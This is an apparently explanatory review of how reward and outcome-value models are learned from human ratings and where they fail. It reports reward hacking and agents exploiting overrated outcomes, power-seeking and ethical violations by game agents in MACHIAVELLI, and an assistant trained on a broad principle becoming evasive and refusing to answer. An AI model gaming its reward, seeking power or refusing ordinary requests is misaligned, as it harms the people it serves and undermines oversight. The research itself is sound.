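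When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. A program that produces any pair of planner and reward can also produce the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs. The absurd pairs are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also changes the length very little, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

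Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include many such details.

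Ratings are also behaviour, so asking people for their opinions doesn't escape the problem. The Bradley–Terry formula fits a set of choices equally well if we flip the sign of every score and assume that raters prefer the worse option. The choices alone can't rule out this second reading, though nobody takes it seriously. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to rival scientific theories that always make the same predictions. A scientist can use either theory, since only the predictions matter to her, but the developer of an outcome-value model has to choose, because an agent trained on the reversed scores would do the opposite of one trained on the originals.

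Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers must add normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They don't think this is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, and so must already share such assumptions. The result rules out learning values from observation alone, but accepting a few assumptions that nearly everyone shares is a small concession.

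### How much a wrong model of people matters

The assumptions will never be exactly right, so it matters how much the inferred reward changes when they are slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied this for rewards inferred from what people do in a task, and some of its results were discouraging and others encouraging.

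A tiny error in the developer's model of a person can, in principle, make the inferred reward badly wrong. When actions can vary continuously, any set of observed actions could have come from a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, for whom those actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person's bias would have to fall on exactly the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

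The good news is a bound that holds under a smoothness condition. Let θ* be the numbers that define the true reward and θ̃ the numbers the developer infers. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the developer's model of people is from their real behaviour, averaged over the situations they actually meet, and c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.04, and halving D halves the bound. Roughly, the condition requires that when an outcome becomes more rewarding, people never become less inclined to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not switch her to vanilla. This sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

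In experiments with grid worlds and a Moon-landing game, small errors in the model of people did not produce large errors in the reward. This held for several simulated biases and for a bias derived from real players.

This is a good reason to work on better models of human judgement, but it doesn't overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Hong and colleagues assume that a developer with the right model of people could identify a unique true reward from the data. A developer who badly misunderstands people has a large D and may be unable to tell from the data. The bound also limits the error in the reward's parameters, not the harm that follows. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, a small difference between two rewards can have large effects in some environments, and the three-state example is one of them.

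Developers could also try to learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, replacing an exact planning method with a learned approximation did more harm than the added flexibility did good. The paper recommends combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

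### Raters who disagree

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs concern one person with one reward function, but an outcome-value model learns from many people. Dragan mentions that people want different things and that what they want changes over time, and an AI system may influence that change. Even a perfect model of each rater's errors would not determine how to combine the raters' preferences.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change the values people report. Developers correcting for bias would therefore have to decide whose view of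 rationality to use, and from what point in time.

A single score can hide how raters' preferences differ. Suppose a household robot can tidy the papers on a kitchen counter or leave them alone, and raters choose tidying 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula scores tidying higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The difference is the same whether every rater is nearly indifferent, or 60% always prefer tidying and 40% always prefer that the papers be left alone. In the first case the robot can do either without upsetting anyone much, but in the second it would do better to find out what the kitchen's owner prefers.

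The developers could fit a separate score for each group. Suppose the 60% favour tidying by 3 points and the 40% favour leaving the papers by 6. The first group then chooses tidying about 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so tidying wins about 57% of all comparisons, and a single model fitted to everyone puts it ahead by 0.3. But the average of the two groups' score differences, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, which favours leaving the papers. The results differ because the pooled model depends mostly on how many people prefer each option, while the average gives more weight to the group with the larger score difference.

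Averaging the scores from separate group models isn't obviously better than using a pooled score. A larger gap between two outcomes' scores means only that a group chooses between them more consistently, which may be because the difference is easy to see rather than because it matters much to them. Separate models let us see that the groups disagree, which a pooled score doesn't, but we still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

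Removing contested cases, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, makes the labels more consistent but leaves the model with no training labels for those cases. This was reasonable for testing whether models can learn shared judgements, but an outcome-value model in use must also score outcomes that people dispute.

### What more data would fix

Chance errors shrink as developers collect more ratings. If individual ratings of an outcome vary by about 2 points, the average of 100 independent ratings is typically off by 0.2, and the average of 10,000 by 0.02. An error of 1 point that all the raters share stays at 1 point however many ratings developers collect.

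More varied data also helps with features that are good only in moderation. Dragan's example is a model that learns from raters who like a few emojis in an answer, and then fills every answer with them. Ratings of answers crowded with emojis would correct this. Until developers have such ratings, she recommends they keep a range of possible reward functions instead of settling on one, so that the system can stay uncertain about whether people want more emojis. She adds that systematically biased feedback will still lead the system to wrong conclusions.

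| Source of error | Effect of more ratings of the same kind | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Shrinks steadily | Clearer questions |
| Too few kinds of outcome | Little, unless the new outcomes are different | Deliberately varied outcomes, and a model that records its uncertainty |
| Mistakes that raters share | The model learns them more exactly | Other evidence about value, such as reports made during an experience |
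| Means rated as ends | None, since the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons | Separate estimates of reward and value |
| Values and biases that fit the same behaviour | None, even with complete knowledge of behaviour | Assumptions about what people want and how they err |
| Disagreement between raters | A better estimate of how many people hold each view | Records of who gave each rating, and a rule for combining them |

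The usual test of a reward model won't reveal mistakes that the raters share. Developers train the model on some of the ratings and check how well it predicts the rest. Shared mistakes appear in both sets, so a model that has learned them will score higher than one that has avoided them.

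## How accurate the model must be

No learned model will match human value exactly, so developers need to know how much error they can tolerate. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth told Tyre that a reward model could be a little off as long as it was "approximately-correct everywhere". He expected human ratings to fail this condition, because in many situations they are far from what people want.

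Wentworth's answer depends on his interpretation of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once somebody optimises for it. He thought this happens when the measure is wildly wrong, and that small errors alone would not cause it.

Tyre had two objections. When he was 20, he tried to read as many pages a day as he could, and he drifted towards light, quick books. The page count failed in this ordinary case because it was a crude version of what he cared about. He also pointed out that some situations are so unlikely that a model's errors about them don't matter.

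The first objection depends on what "approximately correct" means. Tyre suggested that it means the score and the true value never differ by more than some reasonably sized constant. A page count doesn't meet this definition, since 200 pages of a thriller may be worth much less to him than 20 pages of a hard textbook. His example is therefore consistent with Wentworth's claim, but it shows that a measure can be badly wrong about ordinary things. Tyre largely gave up the second objection. A powerful AI would create options that nobody had thought of, so developers can't say in advance which situations they may ignore.

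### A bound for small errors

Tyre's definition makes Wentworth's claim easy to prove. Let v(o) be the true value of an outcome and r(o) its score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let o* be the best outcome the agent can bring about and ô the one with the highest score. Then

v(ô) ≥ r(ô) − ε ≥ r(o*) − ε ≥ v(o*) − 2ε

The first step holds because the model overrates ô by at most ε, the second because no outcome scores higher than ô, and the third because the model underrates o* by at most ε. An agent that picks the highest-scoring outcome therefore gets one worth at most 2ε less than the best. For example, suppose ε is 1 and the best outcome is worth 10 but scores 9.1. An outcome worth 8.2 can score 9.2, so the agent would pick it and get 1.8 less than the best outcome is worth.

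The proof doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so a more powerful search can't increase the loss beyond 2ε. The bound also covers plans with uncertain results, because averaging over outcomes can't make the error larger than ε. But if the agent collects a score at every step, the errors add up, and over 100 steps the bound grows to 200ε.

Whether ε is small depends on the choices open to the agent. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, an error of 2 points seems small relative to scores that range from −1 to 20, but the agent's average true reward per step can only lie between −1 and 0.19. The agent can never lose more than 1.19 per step, so a bound of 2 or more on that loss holds for any policy. Developers should compare ε with the differences in average true reward between the policies an agent could follow, which may be much smaller than the range of the scores.

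### Which errors matter

The proof needs less than it assumes. It uses only two facts about the model:

- It overrates no outcome by more than ε.
- It doesn't underrate the best outcome by more than ε.

The first condition has to hold for every available outcome, since any of them could get the highest score, while the second has to hold only for the best one. If the model overrates no outcome by more than a and underrates the best outcome by b, the loss is at most a + b, however badly the model underrates everything else. For example, a model that scored one of the best plans correctly and gave −1,000 to every other plan would cause no loss. The same argument works for outcomes other than the best. If the model correctly scores an outcome worth 9, the agent gets at least 9 − a, even if the model badly underrates the best outcome.

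Wentworth mentioned a further loophole but didn't work it out. The model can sometimes be more wrong about outcomes that are very bad and that it also scores as very bad, depending on the environment and on how capable the optimiser is. Suppose a catastrophe has a true value of −1,000 but the model scores it −100. An agent that can choose its outcome directly will still avoid it, because nearly everything else scores higher.

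The error matters when plans have uncertain results. Plan A is certain to produce an outcome worth 10. Plan B has a 99% chance of producing an outcome worth 12 and a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe. Plan B is worth 1.88 on average, but the model's scores for it average 10.88, so the agent chooses it over Plan A. An agent can therefore choose the worse plan even when the model gives catastrophes low scores, if those scores aren't low enough.

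One commenter on the dialogue disputed that a model has to be roughly right everywhere. If the score is the true value plus an independent error, choosing higher scores can keep raising the true value even when the errors have no upper limit. For example, if value and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an outcome that scores 10 points above average is worth 5 more than average, with the other 5 points due to error, and one that scores 20 above is worth 10 more.

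The mathematics is right, but it assumes that the error is independent of the value. Another commenter replied that misspecified measures don't usually go wrong this way, and the first commenter agreed that independence was probably the weakest part of the argument. The assumption poorly describes the errors that matter for an outcome-value model. For example, when an empty log hides a failed installation, the score is too high because the outcome is bad in a way the model can't detect.

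### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers can't measure a model's largest error directly, and the average error on ratings kept out of training can be very far from it.

Suppose a model scores one outcome in a million 100 points too high and every other outcome correctly, so its average error is 0.0001. The overrated outcome is worth −80 but scores 20, and no other outcome is worth more than 10. An agent that looks at N random outcomes and picks the one with the highest score will choose the overrated one whenever it comes up, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ. If the agent would otherwise have picked an outcome worth about 10, it loses about 90 points of value.

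| Random outcomes searched | Chance of finding the overrated one | Average loss from the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 8.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 57 |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% | 89 |

A test on 10,000 random outcomes would miss the bad outcome 99 times in 100, and the model would then appear perfect. Developers would need about three million ratings for a 95% chance of including the bad outcome. Researchers use the term "error–regret mismatch" for low error in testing combined with high regret in use.

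Training does not search at random, so these figures are only a guide. If outcomes similar to the bad one also score a little too highly, training can move towards it gradually and reach it much sooner. If they do not, training may never reach it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove general limits for a similar kind of search. A language model, the base policy, writes N answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let s be the reward model's root-mean-square error, which is the square root of its average squared error on answers from the base policy. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most

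C·R/N + s·√N

where R is the top of the reward scale and C measures how rarely the base policy produces the answers one hopes to match. If the ideal is one particular answer and the base policy gives it once in 1,600 attempts, C is 1,600.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second grows because the batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the model overrates. Picking the best of N makes any given answer at most N times as likely as under the base policy. The average squared error can therefore grow by at most a factor of N, and its square root by at most √N. In the one-in-a-million example, s is 0.1, so the second term is about 3 for a thousand outcomes and 100 for a million, compared with actual losses of 0.09 and 57. The bound is very loose for the small search and fairly close for the large one.

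Huang and colleagues also show that any method of choosing among the answers has a regret of at least s·√C/4 in at least one case. With s at 0.1 and C at 1,600, that is 1 point, or ten times the typical error. Picking the best of N does worse than this limit. Even with the best choice of N, its worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to s^(2/3), so reducing the model's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the worst-case regret by a factor of only 100.

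These bounds describe the worst case for a given average error, and the researchers say that their way of measuring error may make the bounds too cautious. A real model whose errors are spread evenly would do better, but developers can't tell from the average error whether they have such a model.

### Searching less hard

If developers can't rule out rare, large errors, they can limit how strongly the agent seeks out high scores. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picks an action at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. An agent that picks from the top 1% can make any action at most 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of picking at random from the whole distribution. In the one-in-a-million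 example, the average overrating of 0.0001 can grow to at most 0.01, however many outcomes the agent considers.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary human actions already carry a serious risk, a limit of 100 times that risk offers little protection. The multiplier also compounds when the agent chooses separately at each step, since three choices from the top 1% can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

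Huang and colleagues' own method, inference-time pessimism, limits the search in a similar way. It multiplies an answer's probability under the base policy by max(0, (score − t)/β), where t is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Even a very high score raises an answer's probability only in proportion to how far the score exceeds t, however many answers the agent draws. With β at 0.1 and scores up to 10, no answer becomes more than about 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy.

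If β is tuned to the model's error and the base policy's coverage, regret is within a constant factor of the theoretical limit. Developers seldom know either quantity. But for any β, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of answers grows, whereas the guarantee for best-of-N selection worsens steadily beyond a certain N. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N selection rose and then fell as N increased, in line with the theory.

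Another approach is to lower the scores of outcomes the model knows little about. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards fitted to comparisons, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. As comparisons accumulate, the fitted reward converges on the true one along the directions that the comparisons cover. But they construct a case with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

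In the same case, an agent that ranks actions by the lower end of a confidence interval does well, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This method discounts actions that rarely appear in the comparisons. Suppose a familiar plan scores 9, give or take 1, and an unfamiliar one scores 12, give or take 6. The lower ends are 8 and 6, so the agent picks the familiar plan.

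The one-sided bound applies when each outcome is scored by the lower end of its interval. If the intervals are right, the lower end never exceeds the true value, so no outcome is overrated and a is 0. The only remaining loss comes from underrating the best outcome, and is at most the width of that outcome's interval. Developers then need good data about only one excellent outcome. But if raters share a mistake, more ratings narrow the interval around the wrong value. Zhu and colleagues assume there are no such mistakes.

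### Rewards that cannot be exploited

One can also ask for a reward that is safe to increase by any means, without measuring its errors. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other. In practice, one function is the true reward and the other is a proxy that developers train on.

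Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring fine differences in the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting them equally is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, an equal count scores cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen, even though those two are worth only 2.5 together.

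These proxies can be safe because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Once an agent may also choose at random, almost no proxy is safe. Suppose three policies are truly worth 0, 6 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 4 and 10, which is the same order. Add a policy that flips a coin at the start to decide whether to follow the worst policy or the best. It is worth 5 on average by both measures, so it is worse than the middle policy by the true reward but better by the proxy.

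To rule out every such reversal, the proxy must agree with the true reward about all values, apart from the unit and zero point. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can use any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It still holds if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

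The theorem is compatible with the 2ε bound, though it sounds far more alarming. In the coin example, switching from the middle policy to the coin flip loses 1 point, and the policy with the highest proxy value is still the best one. A proxy counts as hackable if any reversal exists, however small, so a proxy with tiny errors everywhere is almost always hackable even though it is almost always harmless.

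Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting reversals by how likely they are to arise in training. The definition also treats the two functions alike, so policies that are excellent by the true reward and poor by the proxy count against the proxy. Complex policies of this kind are little cause for worry, since an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition relative to a base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters, but the two may differ by any amount in situations it rarely or never reaches. This definition fits ordinary reward models better and, like Huang and colleagues' theorems, places the dangerous errors in those rarely reached situations.

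The strict result is relevant to the X-and-only-X problem because it implies that a task classifier is bound to be hackable as a proxy for everything people value, so no reward for a narrow task is safe to increase by every possible route. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk exploitation, which is an argument for using an outcome-value model. They add that encoding those values may be intractable, and that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" too. They recommend training with such rewards in a controlled setting and checking the resulting policy before deploying it.

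### How large a penalty has to be

A model that only supplies a penalty for side effects needs a different kind of accuracy. A penalty with weight λ deters the agent from a harm only if

λ × predicted harm > gain in task reward from causing it

Suppose that breaking a vase lets a robot finish sooner, which is worth 2 points, but does 5 points of harm. If the model predicts a harm of only 1 and λ is 1, breaking the vase scores 2 − 1 = 1 point more than leaving it intact, so the robot breaks it. The model correctly identified the harm but underestimated its size. It therefore overrated the value of the whole outcome by 4 points, and the true result is 3 points worse than if the robot had left the vase intact.

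Raising λ above 2 would save this vase, but λ also applies to every other prediction. Suppose someone asks for an omelette worth 10, and using up the eggs does a harm of 1, but the model predicts a harm of 6. The robot refuses to make the omelette once λ exceeds about 1.67.

| Side effect | Gain from causing it | True harm | Predicted harm | Right choice | λ that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
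| Breaking the vase | 2 | 5 | 1 | Avoid | Above 2 |
| Using the eggs | 10 | 1 | 6 | Accept | Below 1.67 |

A single weight λ on predicted harm works only if the ratio of gain to predicted harm is lower for every side effect the agent should avoid than for every one it should accept. A larger λ would fully correct a model that underestimated all harms by the same factor, but not one that underestimated some harms and overestimated others.

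The proportional error is therefore what matters. Suppose every prediction is between half and twice the true harm. With λ at 1, the robot may cause a harm of 5 for a gain of just over 2.5. With λ at 2, the weighted prediction is never below the true harm, so the robot never causes a harm greater than the gain. But it may be as much as four times the true harm, so the robot could turn down a job worth nearly 20 to avoid a harm of 5. Developers who know the size of the model's errors can set λ to prevent either mistake, but not both.

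The accuracy needed also depends on how much the agent gains from a side effect. If it gains nothing, any positive prediction of harm is enough to discourage the side effect, so even a crude model could prevent much careless damage. If it does gain, the model must also get the size of the harm right. If the model predicts no harm, as it would for a radio transmitter that no rater had noticed, no λ is large enough to discourage the agent. An agent with many possible shortcuts will also favour the ones whose harm the model underestimates most, so predictions that are good on average aren't enough here either.

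### Why comparisons may not fix the scale

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that different reward functions can produce exactly the same preferences, in which case no amount of preference data can tell them apart. This is harmless if every function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

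Whether an error in scale matters depends on how the model is used. Doubling all the scores of an outcome-value model leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so an agent trained on total predicted value would behave the same way. But if developers subtract a learned harm score from a hand-written task reward, doubling the harm score doubles the penalty, which can change which policy ranks highest.

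Suppose raters see only pairs of accidents and never make a random mistake. They always prefer a scratched floor to a broken vase, and a broken vase to a house fire. Harm scores of 1, 5 and 1,000 fit these choices perfectly, but so do scores of 1, 2 and 3. With λ at 1, an agent using the second set would burn down a house to gain 4 points of task reward.

Random mistakes give Bradley–Terry scores a scale, but that scale depends on how consistent the raters are. Zhu and colleagues note that all the rewards in the formula can be divided by a number that represents noise, which they set to 1. With that convention, the 99.3% in the earlier vase example corresponds to a gap of 5. If hurried raters valued the vase just as much but chose the intact one only 92.4% of the time, the gap would be 2.5, and a penalty fitted to their choices would be half as large.

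The size of a large harm is even harder to learn from comparisons. A gap of 10 implies that 99.995% of choices go the same way, barely more than for a gap of 5. With Christiano and colleagues' correction for careless answers, doubling the harm from 5 to 10 changes about six answers in a thousand, and larger harms produce practically identical choices. Comparisons between a severe accident and no accident therefore give the least information about the size of the harm, even though errors there would be the most serious.

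Developers can measure harm better by asking raters about trade-offs. If raters would not accept a broken vase in return for a job worth 4 but would accept it for a job worth 6, the harm lies between 4 and 6 in the task's units. No household task is worth a house fire, so for severe harms developers have to ask about small risks, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire. The answers then depend on how raters treat small probabilities.

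## Using one model across many tasks

An outcome-value model that worked only on the tasks it was trained on would be of little use to developers. Krakovna and colleagues doubted that what an agent learned from human feedback in some situations would carry over to others, but they didn't test this. Other researchers have since tested learned judges on unfamiliar games, conversations and office work.

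### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest early test. It uses Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 Infocom text adventure games in which the player types commands such as "open door" and reads what happens next. The games give rewards for progress, mostly regardless of whether the player's actions are moral. On the routes experts worked out for finishing the games, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral by the annotators' standards.

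The annotators were students who learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked every line where something morally significant happens, and recorded whether it is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2 and trespassing is a 1. An act marked as bad has something bad about it, even if the circumstances might justify it. When two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the seriousness 95% of the time.

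These marks measured how the agents behaved. The judge that steered the agents was a language model trained on separate data from ETHICS, the collection of moral judgements in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It was trained on the part of ETHICS that covers commonsense morality in short everyday scenarios, not on the pleasantness rankings described earlier.

The ordinary agent has one language model that proposes commands and a second network that estimates Q(c, a), the future game reward from giving command a in situation c. The steered agent replaces this estimate with

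Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × [1 if f(a) > τ, otherwise 0]

where f(a) is the judge's immorality score for the command. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which is large enough to ban almost any command the judge flags. They set the threshold τ so that the judge would wrongly flag 10% of harmless commands. This step used the marks in the games, so the judge did need a little information from its new setting. Another version of the agent used the marks themselves in place of the judge, which amounts to having perfect labels.

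Each agent started at five different points along the expert's route. In the table, immorality is the total seriousness of an agent's harmful acts towards others in one attempt, and completion is the share of the remaining score the agent earned.

| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Ordinary | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Steered by the learned judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
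| Steered by perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert's route | 14.12 | 100% |

The learned judge reduced the agent's immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives a 64% reduction, which is roughly the result of dividing the drop by the lower immorality figure instead of the higher one. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, although two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total drop.

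The same steering method reduced immorality by 96% when it used perfect labels, so most of the harm that remained under the learned judge came from the judge's errors. The judge was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of commonsense questions from ETHICS. It would rate an immoral command from the games as worse than a harmless one about 72.5% of the time.

Part of the difficulty was that the judge received only the word "I" followed by the command, without the situation or the game's reply. "I open the valve" was the same input whether the valve watered a garden or flooded a room full of people. The experiment therefore tested whether moral judgements about short descriptions of actions carry over to new games, and did not test judgements of outcomes.

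Hendrycks and colleagues also tried something closer to a learned reward, subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward after each act that the judge flagged. Immorality fell to 2.15 with the learned judge and 1.26 with perfect labels, so this worked less well than changing Q directly. But the two penalties differed greatly in size, so the comparison is hard to interpret. The researchers pointed out that a reward has the advantage of arriving after the act, so it can take the consequences into account, but their learned judge still read only the command.

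A judge trained on the pleasantness rankings, the part of ETHICS closest to ratings of outcomes, left immorality at 2.44. The most serious acts occurred at a rate of 0.040 per attempt, compared with 0.054 under the commonsense judge, but they were so rare that the difference is weak evidence.

The results also provide little evidence about what happens when a task rewards harm. Every trained agent earned less than 4% of the available score, and the expert's route to the end of each game involved far more immorality than any agent committed. Avoiding harm barely lowered scores in the small part of the games that the agents managed to play.

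### Reward and harm in MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark in which the player picks from a list of choices instead of typing commands. It has 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes. Labels on the choices record ethical violations such as deception and killing, gains in power, and losses to the well-being of other characters. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on ten of the benchmark's test games. They scaled the scores for power-seeking and violations so that an agent choosing at random gets 100.

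| Agent | Share of possible points | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on game reward | 29.7% | 164 | 162 |
| Trained on game reward with a penalty from a judge | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Trained on game reward, then half steered by a judge | 15.6% | 96 | 100 |
| Fully steered by a judge | 11.9% | 88 | 95 |

An agent trained only on the game's reward committed 62% more violations than a random player. The agent in the third row, from the original benchmark, was trained with a judge that lowers Q for harmful choices, much as in Jiminy Cricket. Lowering Q this way removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations and reduced the score by 2 percentage points.

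Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves a trained agent as it is and mixes its choices with a judge's:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_judge(a)

Here P_agent and P_judge are the probabilities that the agent and the judge give to choice a. The last two rows use α = 0.5 and α = 1, and average over agents that each avoided one kind of harm. Mujtaba and colleagues say that their method outperforms a penalty applied during training. It did reduce violations further, but at α = 0.5 the extra reduction of about 6 came with a 12-percentage-point drop in score. At α = 1, the agent earned no more than a random player. This is probably because an agent trained with a penalty can learn another way to win, whereas steering a finished agent only blocks some steps of its existing strategy.

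Their judges were separate classifiers for each kind of harm, trained on one set of games and tested on another. On the new games, they were right 88.8% of the time on average and caught 89.6% of the harmful choices. This is good evidence that they transfer to new stories, but both sets of labels came from the same benchmark, so the judges faced the same questions in training and testing. At these average rates, rare harms would still be a problem because false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. Among 20,000 harmless choices and 100 killings, a classifier would catch about 90 of the killings and raise more than 2,000 false alarms.

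Using a separate judge for each harm can also push an agent from one harm to another. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from killing, the agents tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative. A single model of overall value could at least weigh a lie against a death, whereas the killing classifier ignores lies.

### Asking about dangerous states in advance

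A judge is most likely to fail in situations unlike those in its training data, including many of the dangerous ones, because people don't want to cause accidents to collect labels. ReQueST, a method from Reddy and colleagues, is meant to supply this missing data by having a user label imagined behaviour before any agent acts.

Besides the navigation task described earlier, Reddy and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and on a car-racing game. They report that its reward models transferred well to new environments and that it needed fewer labels than the methods they compared it with.

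"New environments" has a narrow meaning here. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), which uses ReQueST as a comparison, describes ReQueST as learning rewards that carry over to different starting states. The car may start in an unfamiliar place, but it still has to race. An outcome-value model would have to score tasks such as a delivery or a software repair using what it had learned from other activities.

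The method also needs adjusting for each domain. An outlandish imagined scene may reveal a lot about what the user wants, but it is less likely to happen. Reddy and colleagues found that the best balance between realistic and informative scenes varied by domain. The usefulness of their four ways of choosing scenes also varied by domain, and with how many labels they had already collected. A developer moving to a new kind of work therefore cannot assume that the old settings will uncover its dangers.

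The user must also be able to judge the imagined behaviour. For behaviour too complex to judge unaided, Reddy and colleagues suggest combining ReQueST with evaluation methods such as recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help the user evaluate it.

### Judging by written principles

Language models can apply a written rule to questions they have never seen, so developers can use one model to judge answers on many subjects without collecting labels for each. Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, works this way. One model writes two answers to a question, and a second uses a written principle to estimate how likely each is to be the better one. A reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, then learns from these estimates and supplies the reward for training an assistant.

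*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared narrow principles with a broad one. The narrow version had four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The broad version had nine wordings of roughly the same idea, that the assistant should do what is best for humanity.

On questions about the five traits and closely related ones, the broad version did nearly as well as the narrow one for some traits. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on an identity of its own, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is more weakly connected to the good of humanity. The broad principles worked well on these questions only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters, and not in one with 52 billion.

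The more informative test used 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful. These pairs covered conventional harms, which the questions for the five traits had not targeted. As the narrow preference models grew larger and better at recognising their five traits, they became less accurate on these pairs. The large preference model with the broad principles beat even a preference model that Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

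Kundu and colleagues then tested two possible causes separately. They trained a preference model on the same questions and answers as the narrow one, but with the broad principles, and it did better. Another, trained with the broad principles and a wider range of questions, did better still at recognising harm. Both changes therefore helped the preference model generalise. Variety in the answers may matter too, since preference models worked better when a small model had written the answers than when a large one had.

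The broad principle was less reliable as a reward. An assistant trained with it and with people's judgements of helpfulness was nearly as harmless as one trained on specific rules about harm. An assistant trained with the principle but without those judgements became evasive after about 250 training steps and started sending people to human experts instead of answering. It was the safest of the three assistants Kundu and colleagues compared on an automatic score for harmfulness, but crowdworkers, who were told to mark down evasion, ranked it lower as training went on. The evasive assistant resembles the coffee robot that stays still to avoid any risk to the vase.

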